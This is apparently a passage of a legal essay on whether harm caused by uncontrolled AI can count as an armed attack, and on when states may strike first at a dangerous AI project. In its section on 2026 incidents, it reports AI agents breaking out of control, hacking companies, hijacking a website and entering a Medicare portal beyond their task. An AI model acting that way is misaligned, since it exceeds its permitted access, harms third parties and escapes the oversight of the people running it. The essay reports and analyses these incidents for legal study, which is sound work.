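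Buchan's last example comes closest to a rogue AI. A state sends out software to copy data, but the software autonomously deletes files or shuts down networks. Buchan would hold the state responsible, rather than treat this as an unforeseen event that breaks the chain of causation, because nobody should deploy a system without being reasonably confident of how it will behave. This is at least as much a proposal for what the law should require as a report of what it does require. Buchan assumed that the technology had not reached this stage, but that assumption looks dated after the events of 2026.

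### An AI that no human directed

Van Benthem asks a similar question about sovereignty in EJIL: Talk! (October 2026). A state uses an AI model to defend itself, and the model, without its operators' knowledge, mounts an operation that interferes with another state's sovereignty. The operators may not have wanted to cause harm or been able to reliably predict that the model would. Whether this breaches the other state's sovereignty depends on whether the obligation to respect sovereignty requires intent, and van Benthem looks for the answer in governments' published positions on cyber operations.

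The question about sovereignty has lower stakes. A state held responsible for accidentally breaching another's sovereignty may owe an apology or compensation, but if an accident can be an armed attack, the victim may be entitled to bomb the state responsible. One could consistently accept that accidents can breach sovereignty and deny that they can be armed attacks. Buchan's argument for objective responsibility does not by itself prove that accidental force gives the victim a right of self-defence.

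Buchan and van Benthem both start from an AI that a state has deployed. If the AI belongs to a company and no official had any part in its actions, lawyers cannot judge those actions by what a state should have foreseen. There is a separate dispute over whether a private attacker can commit an armed attack at all, and Terranova (2023), in *Protecting State Sovereignty in the Age of Emerging Technologies*, calls the reading that allows it controversial. But even lawyers who accept that reading are usually thinking of terrorist groups, whose members do intend their attacks.

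A host state would therefore say that the harm was an industrial accident. In 1986 the Chernobyl disaster spread radioactive fallout over much of Europe, but no government claimed that the Soviet Union had attacked it. If only effects mattered, a sufficiently deadly reactor accident would seem to be an armed attack, and hardly anyone wants that result.

The means used may limit what counts as an armed attack. Buchan notes that armed force requires the use of a weapon, which can be of any kind, including a cyber weapon. A leaking reactor is not a weapon, but an AI that breaks into hospital networks and disables them is doing what a military cyber unit would do. One objection is that a weapon needs a user, and here there is none. No court has considered the point. The effects-based view seems more persuasive for a system that keeps finding and disabling new targets, because self-defence exists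 to stop continuing harm and the victim needs protection just as much if nobody intended it. A single burst of damage that has already ended is much easier to call an accident.

### The incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI agents broke into other people's systems without being instructed to. In July, agents run by the American company OpenAI compromised Hugging Face, a developer of computational tools. According to *Australia's AI complacency*, a commentary on Australian security policy, OpenAI admitted that two of its most capable models had worked together to break out. In September, Reuters reported that a "swarm" of OpenAI agents had hijacked a German website in the spring and turned it into a bulletin board for other AI agents.

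Van Benthem also mentions four incidents involving an early version of Claude, made by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, which had hacked three companies during training. In the Lowy Institute's *Hostile acts without intent*, Alpert adds that Anthropic's agents kept attacking outside infrastructure for hours after the company's logs showed that the target was out of bounds.

The Hugging Face and German incidents were clearly not armed attacks. The intrusion into a company's systems and the takeover of a website caused no reported deaths or physical damage, and neither stopped an essential service. Van Benthem treats the year's incidents as matters between companies, or between companies and governments, that might one day affect relations between states. For the affected governments, the relevant legal questions concerned criminal law, compensation and possibly sovereignty.

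The Australian incident came nearer to a dispute between states because the target was a government system. On 18 June, an OpenAI model researching public healthcare costs got into non-public parts of a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI discovered this on 11 August and told the government on 10 September. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologises for the access, which took place during internal training and evaluation, and for its response.

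Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, the model reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, says it also wrote files to an internal server, which OpenAI's published account does not confirm. Both OpenAI and Albanese say there is no evidence that anyone's personal records were accessed.

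Prime Minister Albanese called the incident a "hack" and "unacceptable". *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that he described it in a speech at the United Nations and told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that Australia was disappointed by the late disclosure. Three other government systems may also have been affected. This was strong language for a breach by an ally's company, but neither term comes from the law on force, and the complaint about disclosure went to Altman. Alpert finds no suggestion that Washington or OpenAI ordered the intrusion, and observes that Australians would have assumed a deliberate political act if the company had been Russian or Chinese.

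The breach was far too minor to be an armed attack. Buchan argues that merely placing software in another state's networks is not force, however large the intrusion, because the ban on force concerns harmful effects. Even if the model wrote files to the server, nothing suggests that this disabled anything. The American view that any unlawful use of force is an armed attack would not change the answer. Australia therefore never had to decide whether an armed attack must be intentional, so its restraint is not evidence either way.

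The incidents matter more for foreseeability. Before 2026, a government could perhaps have said that nobody expected an AI to break into foreign systems while working on an ordinary research task. After several public admissions, a state that deploys the same kind of agent without strong safeguards would find it difficult to argue that the resulting damage was unforeseeable under Buchan's test.

### Cases 1 and 2

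Case 1 has a strong claim to meet the gravity threshold. If a foreign air force had killed forty people and knocked out hospitals and power supplies, few lawyers would doubt that this was an armed attack, and the acting state would not need to rely on the American view. Counting the incidents together should also cause little difficulty, because one system in one data centre is behind all of the harm. The acting state would still need medical and technical evidence linking the deaths to the outages, because the host's lawyers would examine each death individually.

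The case for calling this an armed attack is weakest on intention. On the stricter view of the law, the incident is a serious accident rather than an armed attack unless there is evidence that the host government wanted it. Without that evidence, the acting state would have to rely on the view of most of the Tallinn experts that scale and effects are enough. That argument is respectable, but no court has endorsed it, and the host's request for 48 hours makes the incident look more like an accident that the host is trying to end.

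That could change if the host government took over the data centre and kept the system running. Buchan notes that even writers who require hostile intent accept "oblique" intent, where a state is virtually certain that its operation will have forcible effects, whether or not it wants them. A government that knew the AI was killing patients abroad and deliberately kept it running would come close to having oblique intent, but one that merely failed to work out how to shut it down in time would not.

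Case 2 does not meet the test, because an unfinished training run has no scale or effects to measure. The danger may be much greater than in case 1, but gravity depends only on harm already done. Whether a state may respond before an attack occurs depends on how imminent the attack is. State backing does not make the training an armed attack either, since it only shows that the training is the conduct of the state backing it.

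The acting state still has a good reason to send its agencies' assessment to the host now. If the host finishes the system, deploys it and loses control, a detailed warning would make it very hard for the host to claim that no reasonable state could have expected the damage.

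## How close a threat must be before a state may strike first

The project in case 2 has harmed nobody, so the acting state can claim self-defence only if the right applies before an attack begins. Governments disagree about whether it does. Those that think so usually trace the right to the burning of a steamboat in 1837.

### The *Caroline*

That winter, rebels against British rule in Canada held Navy Island, on the Canadian side of the Niagara River. American sympathisers used a steamboat, the *Caroline*, to supply them with weapons, although the United States was officially neutral. On the night of 29 December, militia under Royal Navy command crossed the border, seized the boat, set it on fire and sent it over Niagara Falls. Two people died, according to *Attorney General’s speech at the International Institute for Strategic Studies*, Wright's statement of the British government's view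 of self-defence as of January 2017.

Britain said it had acted in self-defence. Daniel Webster, the US Secretary of State, replied that Britain would have to show a "necessity of self-defence" that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Even then, the British force could do nothing unreasonable or excessive. Britain accepted this standard and maintained that it had met it. In 1946, the Nuremberg Tribunal borrowed Webster's words when it rejected Germany's claim to have invaded Norway to forestall an Allied landing.

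Wright treats Webster's formula as a description of an imminent attack. Just Security's *The United Kingdom’s “Modern Law of Self-Defence”* objects that Webster was describing the need to act, not the attack. The distinction matters because a state may need to act today against an attack that is still a month away.

The *Caroline* is also a weak precedent for striking first. The boat had reportedly been carrying weapons to a rebellion that was already under way, and in 1837 no treaty banned states from using force against each other. Just Security notes that the International Law Commission, the UN body that drafts and codifies international law, thinks the incident has no direct relevance to the modern law of self-defence. Webster's words remain influential mainly because governments keep quoting them.

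### Three readings of Article 51

Supporters of a narrow right of self-defence cite the words "if an armed attack occurs" in Article 51 of the UN Charter, while supporters of a wider right point out that the article calls the right "inherent".

On the strict reading, a state may use force only once an attack has begun. Most people who hold this view accept that an attack has begun when the missiles are in the air. The Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of 120 states, declared in 2019 that Article 51 "is restrictive and should not be re-written or re-interpreted" and condemned the doctrine of pre-emptive attack. Opinio Juris' *The “Last Window of Opportunity” Test Is Not the Law* (2025) quotes both passages. Among scholars, Dinstein thinks that Article 51 excludes preventive force whatever the shortcomings of the Charter system, according to Leys's *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Crises,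 and Anticipatory Self-Defense* (2020). The International Court of Justice expressly took no view on imminent attacks in its Nicaragua judgment, since neither side had raised them, so Tsagourias goes too far when he uses that judgment to place the court in this camp in Articles of War's *Assessing the Legality of Israel’s Action Against Iran Under International Law* (2025).

The strict reading has a practical advantage, since other governments can see an attack but not a forecast. Its drawback is that a state that waits for the first strike may be unable to respond. Franck, whom Leys also quotes, thinks no law should oblige states to wait for a "perhaps decisive" strike. An Opinio Juris post that opposes any loose test concedes that the strict reading may be too restrictive now that states have hypersonic missiles, but points out that an absurd rule can still be the law.

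On the imminence reading, a state may also act against an attack that is about to happen. Supporters argue that a right the Charter calls "inherent" must be older than the Charter, and so includes whatever customary law allowed before 1945. Opponents reply that the drafters would hardly have written "if an armed attack occurs" if they had meant to keep a wider right. Britain has long held the imminence reading and says that many other states do too. Germany applies the imminence requirement to cyber operations, but strictly. Martynova reports that Germany rejects strikes on a prospective attacker "who has not yet initiated an attack", which puts its position close to the strict reading.

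On the preventive reading, a state may use force against a danger that is still growing. The United States came closest to adopting this reading in its 2002 National Security Strategy. That strategy's chapter *Prevent Our Enemies from Threatening Us, Our Allies, and Our Friends* recalls that lawyers used to look for armies, navies and air forces visibly preparing to attack. Terrorists and "rogue states" could hide weapons of mass destruction and use them without warning, so the government wanted to "adapt the concept of imminent threat". It would act even without knowing when or where the attack would come. *The New National Security Strategy and Preemption* (O'Hanlon and Rice, 2002) pointed out that this stretched pre-emption, which most lawyers accepted against an imminent attack, to cover preventive war.

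The preventive reading has almost no support in the text of Article 51, and the case for it rests on the consequences of waiting. In its strategy, the United States warned other nations not to use pre-emption "as a pretext for aggression", but it gave no test for telling a pretext from a real case. Most international lawyers consider preventive force "legally untenable", according to the legal scholar Milanovic, as reported by Middle East Eye. Delahunty observes that the International Court of Justice has moved in the opposite direction from Washington by reading the right of self-defence more and more narrowly.

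### The UN panel's answer

In September 2003, six months after the invasion of Iraq, UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan warned the General Assembly that unilateral action of this kind was a "fundamental challenge" to the principles that had kept the peace since 1945. He then appointed a High-level Panel, whose report, *A more secure world* (2004), adopted the imminence reading, under which a threatened state may strike first if the attack is imminent, nothing else would deflect it and the response is proportionate.

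The United Nations panel considered the hard case of a state that acquires the ability to make nuclear weapons, allegedly with hostile intent. It acknowledged the argument that the harm could be too great to risk waiting, and that an early strike might do less damage than a late one. But it concluded that a state with good arguments and good evidence for preventive force should take them to the Security Council, which can authorise it. If the Council refuses, the panel reasoned, there will be "by definition, time to pursue other strategies", such as negotiation and deterrence, and to return to the military option later. The panel opposed letting a state act without the Council's approval because "allowing one to so act is to allow all".

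A critic writing for the Hoover Institution found this unrealistic. The critic argued that no responsible policymaker who knew of a planned nuclear strike would wait until it became imminent, and that the gravity and probability of a threat influence such decisions far more than its imminence does. The critic is probably right about how governments behave, but that does not show that the law permits it. The panel's phrase "by definition" is a more serious weakness. A threat that is not imminent today may become imminent before diplomacy has had time to work, and if the threat is a training run, nobody outside the project may notice when that happens.

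### Measuring by the clock or by the last chance

Governments that accept the imminence reading still have to decide whether imminence measures the time left before the attack or the time left to prevent it. Just Security gives an example of each. In the first, an attack is hours away, but a drone overhead can stop it until minutes before the launch. The attack is imminent by the first measure, but the victim doesn't need to fire yet. In the second, an armed group has assembled in one state and will soon disperse to carry out attacks in another. The attacks may be some way off, but the victim can only prevent them by striking before the group disperses.

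Lawyers call the second approach the "last window of opportunity" test. Schmitt, its best-known advocate, proposed it more than twenty years ago. Under the test, a state may strike first if it must act immediately to mount a meaningful defense and the other side "has irrevocably committed itself to attack". In a 2022 article on Russia's invasion of Ukraine, Schmitt divided the test into three elements: the adversary is able to attack, it has decided to attack, and the victim will lose its chance to defend itself unless it acts now. If any element is missing, the use of force is preventive and unlawful.

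The Tallinn Manual applies these ideas to cyber operations. Leys cites it for the *Caroline* standard, but most of its experts also rejected a test based only on timing and favoured the last window of opportunity. They distinguished malware that someone has to trigger from a logic bomb, which runs by itself when certain conditions are met. Planting a logic bomb in another state's systems can be an imminent attack if those conditions are likely to be met. A state that plants malware it might trigger one day has only acquired a capability, and an attack is not imminent until that state decides to use the malware. On this approach, an unfinished AI system looks much more like a capability than a logic bomb, since nobody has put it in the networks of the state considering a strike.

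The number of governments that accept the last-window test is disputed. Opinio Juris counts at most four, namely Australia, Britain, the United States and, since its attack on Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025, probably Israel. It contrasts these with the 120 members of the Non-Aligned Movement. The count of four is about right, but the figure of 120 probably overstates the opposition. The movement's 2019 declaration does not mention the last-window test, and members do not always follow the bloc's line when their own security is at stake. India, a founding member, justified its 2019 air strike on a militant camp in Pakistan as pre-emptive action against an imminent danger. Still, four states cannot create customary law for everyone else, so the last-window test is at best a minority view.

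The post also objects that the test is too flexible. After the 2025 strikes, Schmitt thought it reasonable to relax the first element, so that an adversary likely to acquire a nuclear weapon in the near term would count as already capable, particularly if it could then hide the weapon underground. Opinio Juris asks whether "near-term" means a week, a month or a year, and whether a state whose bombs can't reach deep bunkers may strike earlier than one whose bombs can. The same questions arise for AI. An adversary can copy a finished system out of a data centre much faster than it can bury a warhead. A state with poor cyber capabilities would also reach its last window of opportunity sooner than one that could still disable the system remotely on the final day.

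### The Bethlehem factors

In 2012, Sir Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, published a set of principles on self-defence against non-state attackers such as terrorist groups. Instead of choosing between the clock and the last chance, one of the principles tells governments to judge imminence by all the relevant circumstances, including:

- what kind of threat it is and how immediate;
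- how probable the attack is;
- whether it would belong to a continuing pattern of armed activity;
- how much harm it would probably do if nobody stopped it;
- whether the victim will probably have later chances to act effectively with less harm to bystanders.

A state need not know where the attack will happen or exactly what form it will take, as long as it has a "reasonable and objective basis" for thinking the attack is imminent.

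The United States endorsed this approach in April 2016, and Wright adopted it for Britain nine months later. He turned the factors into questions that British ministers ask before using force, including how certain the attack is, how soon it could come and whether this could be "our last clear opportunity to take action". Australia's Attorney-General took a similar position later in 2017, in a speech reproduced in DIPublico's *The Right of Self-Defence Against Imminent Armed Attack In International Law*.

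Campaigners and scholars both criticised the speech. Rights Watch (UK) argued in *Most significant shift in a generation* that the position dangerously eroded the law, because a threat has to be specific and identifiable before it can be imminent. Just Security complained that Wright never explained how the questions relate to each other. It is unclear, for example, whether Britain thinks it may act when an attack is far off but the last opportunity to stop it is about to pass.

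The most damaging criticism of the factors is that the state applying them decides for itself what is imminent. All the evidence comes from its own intelligence agencies, and the factors have no weights, so a high score on one can always outweigh a low score on another. Gareth Evans, a member of the UN panel, made a similar complaint about preventive force in *When is it right to fight?*, where he wrote that the reacting country remains "in effect, the sole judge" of whether the threat is real. Wright replies that governments must assess threats in good faith and on sound evidence. Tsagourias adds that nobody can prove imminence scientifically and that governments often cannot publish their intelligence. Both points are true, but a government that is mistaken or lying could invoke them just as easily. A test based on time also depends on intelligence, though other states can at least check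 afterwards whether an army was massing at the border.

In case 1, the attack has already begun, so imminence matters only if the AI stops for a while. The factor about a continuing pattern would then help the acting state. It would also help in case 3, since the copies come from a system that has already killed people. Case 2 has no such pattern, and the project has a government behind it, whereas the British position covers attacks by non-state groups. Most importantly, Wright insisted that Britain does not claim a right to use force "to prevent a threat from materialising in the first place", which is very close to what the acting state wants to do in case 2.

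### Case 2 on a calendar

Today is day 0. The agencies expect the project to finish on day 21. Diplomacy needs 10 days, and preparing a strike takes 2 days, which can overlap with the talks. We assume for now, in the acting state's favour, that the system will launch an armed attack as soon as it is complete. No legal text says how many days "imminent" means, so we take it to mean within one day.

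The strict reading requires the acting state to wait until day 21, when the attack begins. If imminence is measured by the clock, the attack becomes imminent on day 20. The last window also falls on day 20, because the data centre will be as easy to hit then as it is today. The order would have to go out on day 18. Talks would have to begin by day 10 to finish in time, and a state that started later would have created its own emergency. The preventive reading allows a strike on day 2, as soon as the aircraft are ready, or on day 10 if the acting state must first try diplomacy.

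The two measures of imminence therefore agree when everyone knows the date. Suppose instead that the agencies can say only that the system will be finished between day 5 and day 60, with every moment in that period equally likely.

| Reading | Earliest strike if completion is on day 21 | Earliest strike if completion is between day 5 and day 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | Day 21, when the attack begins | Whenever the attack begins |
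| Imminence, by the clock | Day 20 | Day 58 |
| Imminence, by the last window | Day 20 | Day 4 |
| Preventive | Day 2, or day 10 after diplomacy | Day 2, or day 10 after diplomacy |

To be sure of striking before the project is complete, the acting state has to hit the data centre on day 4, when talks have had less than half the time they need. Yet there is a 91% chance that the project will still be unfinished on day 10, so the talks could usually have finished first. If the state waits until day 21, there is a 29% chance that the project will already be complete.

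Judging imminence by the clock gives the opposite result. On day 5, the chance that the project will finish within the next day is about 2%. If the project is still running, that chance is 3% on day 30 and 10% on day 50, and it reaches 50% only on day 58. A state that waited for an even chance would almost always act too late, because there is a 96% probability that the system will be finished before day 58.

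Neither result is satisfactory. The last-window test rewards poor intelligence by letting a state that knows less strike sooner, while measuring imminence by the clock takes away nearly all of that state's right to act first. The sensible course is to narrow the range before relying on either measure, for instance by asking the host to admit inspectors or report progress. A refusal would make the acting state's fears more credible but would not prove that an attack is coming.

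The last chance to strike may also come after the system is completed. The host's engineers might test the finished system for weeks on the same servers, where a missile could still reach it, and the chance would then end only when copies began to leave the building. That could happen within hours, as it did in Air and colleagues' experiment. The acting state could therefore have more time than the agencies think, but very little warning before it loses the chance to strike.

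### Three forecasts behind one warning

The agencies' warning combines three forecasts: that the project will finish the system, that nobody will be able to control it, and that it will then attack the acting state. Judging the threat by the calendar means assuming the last two are true, but each forecast needs its own evidence. Satellite images, chip purchases and informants can show whether the project is on schedule. Whether anyone can control the system is a technical judgement, and the host's engineers probably know more about it than foreign spies do. The third forecast is about how a system that does not exist yet will behave.

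The chance that an AI project leads to an attack is the product of the chances of each step along the way, so it can be much lower than any of them. As an invented example, suppose intelligence agencies put the chance that the system is completed at 90%, the chance that a finished system escapes control at 40%, and the chance that an uncontrolled system attacks the acting state at 25%. The chance of an attack by this route is then only 9%. Ministers who are told that the developers are "almost certain to finish" may think that an attack is almost certain too.

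Even under the last-window test, 9% would be too low, since Schmitt requires an attack that is almost certain to occur. Case 2 also lacks the other two elements of the 2022 version, because the adversary has no capability until the system exists and nobody has decided to attack. A defender of the strike could answer that the decision matters only as evidence that an attack will follow, so very strong evidence of another kind should be enough. This is a reasonable way to extend the test to machines, but the state would then have to be nearly certain how the machine will behave. Corn and Jensen's view that China's AI development is very unlikely to be an imminent armed attack fits this analysis.

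The answer would change if the host government planned to use the finished system as a weapon. The acting state would no longer have to show that the system was uncontrollable, and intercepted orders could prove a decision to attack. Articles of War's *Israel (and the United States) vs. Iran* describes a school of thought whose followers would then also look for a record of hostility, a capability in the reasonably foreseeable future and a lack of alternatives. Case 2, as it stands, includes no record of hostility.

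Who would be hurt also matters. If the system would most likely harm the host's own population, the acting state has no attack on itself to prevent. If it would endanger everybody, the acting state is one of many potential victims, and the Charter assigns such general dangers to the Security Council.

### Whether enormous harm makes up for low probability

The acting state can reply that a 9% chance is far too high when the possible harm is catastrophic. The 2002 strategy contains the same idea: "The greater the threat, the greater is the risk of inaction." If an uncontrolled system would kill a million people, a 9% chance of that amounts to 90,000 expected deaths, compared with perhaps 200 from a strike on the data centre.

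Under this arithmetic, the probability needed to justify a strike falls without limit as the number of lives at risk grows. The strike breaks even at a probability of one in 5,000 if a million lives are at risk, and at one in five million if a billion are. No intelligence agency can distinguish one in five million from zero, so a government could justify bombing almost any project by imagining a terrible enough outcome.

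The calculation also leaves out much of the harm a strike could do. If the strike carried a 10% risk of a war that killed a million people, the expected deaths from the war alone would be 100,000, more than the 90,000 the strike was supposed to save. The strike would also save fewer than 90,000, because a bombed project can start again elsewhere. If it lowered the risk from 9% to 6%, it would save 30,000 lives in expectation. The United Nations panel made this comparison the last of its five criteria for legitimate force. The criterion, called "balance of consequences", requires that acting not be likely to turn out worse than doing nothing.

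Another problem arises when many states reason this way. If twenty governments honestly estimate the same danger, some will overestimate it. If each may act alone, the most alarmed government, which is also the most likely to be wrong, decides for all of them.

The argument from gravity has some legal support. The Chatham House Principles, which a group of mostly British international lawyers drew up in 2005, list the gravity of the threatened attack among the factors that determine imminence. But they also list "the possible risks of making a wrong assessment of the danger". Tsagourias relies on the International Court of Justice's advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, which recognises every state's "fundamental right" to survival. But the Court derives from that right a right of self-defence "in accordance with Article 51", so the passage doesn't help a state that cannot satisfy Article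 51.

The gravity of a threat can reasonably lower how certain a state must be before it strikes, perhaps from almost certain to probable. But gravity cannot replace probability, which even the Bethlehem factors treat as a separate question. If a disaster would be enormous but is unlikely, the lawful route is through the Security Council, where a veto may block action. The plea of necessity also requires an "imminent peril", but in that context the peril does not have to involve an armed attack.

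### Letting a machine judge the threat

If people cannot forecast threats well enough, better forecasting might seem to solve the problem. Grimal and Pollard (2022), in *Embodied Artificial Intelligence and Jus ad Bellum Necessity*, propose that the law should let an AI system authorise self-defence against a grave threat that is not imminent. They call the idea highly provocative and accept that the law does not generally allow such action now.

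Grimal and Pollard propose changing the date for which necessity is assessed. Suppose that in 2021 a state perceives a threat that may not materialise until 2029. Force in 2021 cannot be a last resort, because eight years remain to try something else. Under their proposal, the machine would work through every possible move and assess necessity as of 2029. If force will be the only option left by then, the state may use it in 2021. They also argue that the machine can include the aftermath of the conflict in its calculation, and so choose early action when that is likely to do less harm.

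They compare this to a chess engine, which calculates the endgame while it is still choosing an opening. They recall that Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, dismissed a chess app's move as "pointless", and they argue that a machine is the better judge because people cannot follow its reasoning. Much of their discussion concerns propaganda and other influence operations, which they regard as self-defence that states already practise against distant threats. This makes the proposal less radical than it first sounds, but it also weakens the precedent, because most influence operations are not force and states can carry them out without a right of self-defence.

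Chess is a poor model for a crisis between states. In chess, both players see the whole board, the rules are fixed, and neither side gains new kinds of pieces during the game. Governments hide what they have and change their minds, sometimes in response to each other. A machine that could predict eight years of moves should also be able to find a move that avoids the war, which would make force unnecessary.

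Deception is a related risk. Leys thinks that autonomous weapons could improve compliance with the law under the right rules, but also warns of false alarms and of adversaries who deliberately trick the system. Leys begins with the Soviet submarine B-59 during the Cuban Missile Crisis, whose officers believed that American ships were trying to kill them and considered firing nuclear torpedoes in self-defence. Vasili Arkhipov, the second-in-command, refused consent because he did not believe that they were under attack, and he was right. A machine might have done as well as Arkhipov, or better, but it would have had to work from the same misleading signals.

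A state that claims self-defence cannot meet its burden of proof with a calculation that nobody can follow, even if the resulting forecast is very accurate. The host state would also have forecasting systems. If they predicted the acting state's strike, a rule that let states strike first on the basis of a forecast would entitle the host to do so.

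## How states judged earlier strikes on dangerous technology

Governments have never had to judge a strike meant to stop an AI, but they have judged several air strikes on nuclear programmes. Those strikes also aimed to destroy a capability before anyone could use it. Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007. Israel and the United States attacked Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 and began a much larger campaign against Iran in February 2026.

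The International Court of Justice explained in the Nicaragua case how to draw law from such episodes. The Court looks at the legal justification the striking state itself gave, and then at whether other states accepted it. In the judges' view, a state that breaks a rule but defends itself by citing an exception confirms the rule, and a new exception can emerge only if other states share the claim in principle. Corten and Koutroulis (2023) apply this method to Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, which Russia defended with a new reading of self-defence. Most states rejected that claim, and 141 voted in the General Assembly to deplore the invasion.

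### Osirak, 1981

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that Iraq had not yet started up. Israel claimed self-defence. Its government said that Iraq meant to make atomic bombs there and would start the reactor in early July or early September. Bombing it after that, the government said, would spread radioactive fallout over Baghdad. Lawyers later called this kind of reasoning a "last window" argument. The earlier start date was a little over three weeks after the strike, almost the same interval as in case 2.

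Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. It had also accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which reported finding nothing wrong.

Twelve days after the strike, all fifteen members of the UN Security Council, including the United States, voted for *Resolution 487 (1981)*, which strongly condemned the attack as a "clear violation" of the Charter. The resolution called on Israel to refrain from such attacks in future and to open its own nuclear facilities to inspection. It also described the attack as a serious threat to the whole inspection system and recognised Iraq's right to develop nuclear technology for peaceful purposes. In paragraph 6, the Council considered Iraq "entitled to appropriate redress for the destruction it has suffered" and noted that Israel had acknowledged responsibility,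 but it did not set an amount or create a body to collect it.

Israel did not comply. The UN General Assembly's *Resolution 36/27* records its refusal "with concern", along with the decision of the IAEA's member states to suspend assistance to Israel.

Resolution 487 is the best evidence that the law forbids destroying a dangerous facility early, but Council members did not all vote for it on the same grounds. Britain's ambassador applied the *Caroline* standard and found no instant or overwhelming need for self-defence. The American ambassador, Jeane Kirkpatrick, said the United States considered the strike a breach of the Charter only because Israel had not exhausted peaceful means. On that view, a state that had seriously tried diplomacy might have escaped condemnation. The United States accordingly insisted in both of its later letters to the Council about Iran that peaceful measures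 had been exhausted.

Some commentators came to think Israel had been right to strike, particularly after American forces captured recordings in Iraq that revealed Saddam Hussein's plans for a war with Israel. Those recordings do not make the strike lawful, because legality depends on what a state could reasonably know when it acted. Later events also count against the strike as policy. Iraq then pursued a secret weapons programme at other sites, and inspectors learned its size only after the Gulf War of 1991. Historians disagree about how far the bombing caused the secret programme.

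### Syria, 2007

On 6 September 2007, Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at Al-Kibar in eastern Syria. In April 2008, American officials said it was a nearly finished nuclear reactor built with North Korean help, and in 2011 the IAEA concluded that it was very likely a reactor. Israel did not publicly admit the strike until 2018 and sent the Security Council no letter claiming self-defence. Syria complained that Israeli aircraft had entered its airspace but denied having a reactor. The Council adopted nothing, and hardly any government outside the region condemned the attack.

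Under the International Law Commission's 2018 conclusions on customary law, states' failure to react to a practice over time can be evidence that they accept it as law, but only if they were in a position to react and the circumstances called for a reaction. In 2007, Israel offered no legal justification for other governments to accept or reject, and Syria denied that the target was a reactor. The other governments' silence suggests that few of them regretted the loss of the reactor, but it is almost no evidence of whether they thought the strike lawful.

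If the acting state in case 2 sabotaged the training run secretly and the host preferred to hide the loss, the acting state would probably avoid condemnation too. But it would not have reported the operation under Article 51, and in the Nicaragua case the judges treated a missing report as one sign that a state did not believe it was acting in self-defence. If the operation later became public, the state could not use the earlier silence as a defence.

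### Iran, June 2025

On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's board found that Iran had broken its inspection obligations. Israel attacked the next day, hitting nuclear sites, military bases, commanders and scientists. On 22 June, American aircraft and submarines struck nuclear facilities at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. At the start of the year, American intelligence had estimated that Iran was at least a year away from a nuclear warhead for a missile, and had found no final decision to build one.

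Israel gave the Council two justifications, according to The Brussels Times' *European silence on US-Iran tensions exposes cracks in UN Charter defence*. The first was that Israel and Iran were already in an armed conflict, because of Iran's clandestine actions and its support for armed groups that attacked Israel. The second was that this was the "last window of opportunity" to keep Iran from getting nuclear weapons.

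The United States claimed to be defending Israel. Its report to the Council, the UN Security Council's *Letter dated 27 June 2025 from the Chargé d’affaires a.i.* (2025), adds that the strikes "advanced vital United States interests", but advancing a state's interests is not a ground for using force. Opinio Juris' *Jus ad Bellum Under Strain* (2025) points out that the American claim depends on the Israeli one. If Iran had not attacked Israel and was not about to, the United States had no attack to help Israel defend against.

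At the Council's emergency meeting on 22 June, only Israel clearly supported the American strikes. Iran and six other states (Algeria, China, Iraq, Pakistan, Russia and Sierra Leone) doubted or denied that the strikes were lawful. Outside the Council, the legal blog Völkerrechtsblog records criticism from the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, which has 57 members, and from the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation. As with the Non-Aligned Movement, criticism from an organisation does not show that all its members agreed. India, for example, belongs to the Shanghai group but distanced itself from its statement on the Israeli attack.

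Britain told the Council that Iran's nuclear programme was a serious threat, that the United States had acted "to alleviate that threat" and that British forces had not taken part. It did not publicly apply Wright's questions for judging imminence.

The Security Council adopted no resolution condemning the strikes. The United States had voted to condemn its ally in 1981, but this time it was one of the attackers and could veto any resolution. The lack of a resolution is therefore poor evidence that the members had come to accept such strikes.

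### Iran, 2026

The second campaign began on 28 February 2026, while diplomats were preparing another round of talks. The United States reported nearly 2,000 attacks and Israel more than 1,500 missions in the first days, according to *Rechtsfragen zu den US-amerikanischen und israelischen Militäroperationen Epic Fury and Roaring Lion* (2026), an opinion by the German parliament's research service. The strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and many other leaders. They went far beyond the nuclear programme, which makes the campaign a weaker precedent for a limited strike on one facility.

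The American justification had also become broader. In the UN Security Council's *Letter dated 10 March 2026 from the Permanent Representative* (2026), the United States describes the campaign as the latest stage of an "ongoing international armed conflict". It argues that any analysis of imminence must consider Iran's "decades of consistently malign foreign and domestic conduct", going back to the seizure of the American embassy in 1979. On this approach, imminence depends more on the character of the government making the threat than on the timing of an attack.

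In April, the State Department's Legal Adviser, Reed Rubinstein, argued that there was no need to assess imminence because the conflict had been going on for years, as Lewis and Zengerle reported for Reuters. Lawfire's *Three independent justifications for the U.S./Israeli operations against Iran* (2026) sets out the reasoning, which is that states already at war don't have to show a new imminent threat before each attack. This makes sense while the fighting is continuous, since nobody expects an army to justify every battle separately.

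The argument that the earlier conflict was still going on is much less convincing after a ceasefire that had ended the open fighting eight months before. Finucane, a former State Department lawyer, observes in Just Security that the United States itself treated the February hostilities as new, sending a new notification to Congress and a new letter to the Security Council. If past hostility is enough for a conflict to continue in law, a state that was once attacked can strike again years later without showing that another attack is imminent.

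The apparent success of the 2025 strikes also made later strikes harder to justify. President Trump had said the 2025 strikes completely destroyed Iran's main enrichment sites. Shany and Cohen had accepted the ongoing-conflict argument for Israel in 2025, but in Just Security's *The International Community at a Crossroads Over Iran* (2026) they reason that setting the programme back also made the nuclear threat less imminent. Even Schmitt, who had been open to the last-window argument in June 2025, saw no similar justification for the later strikes.

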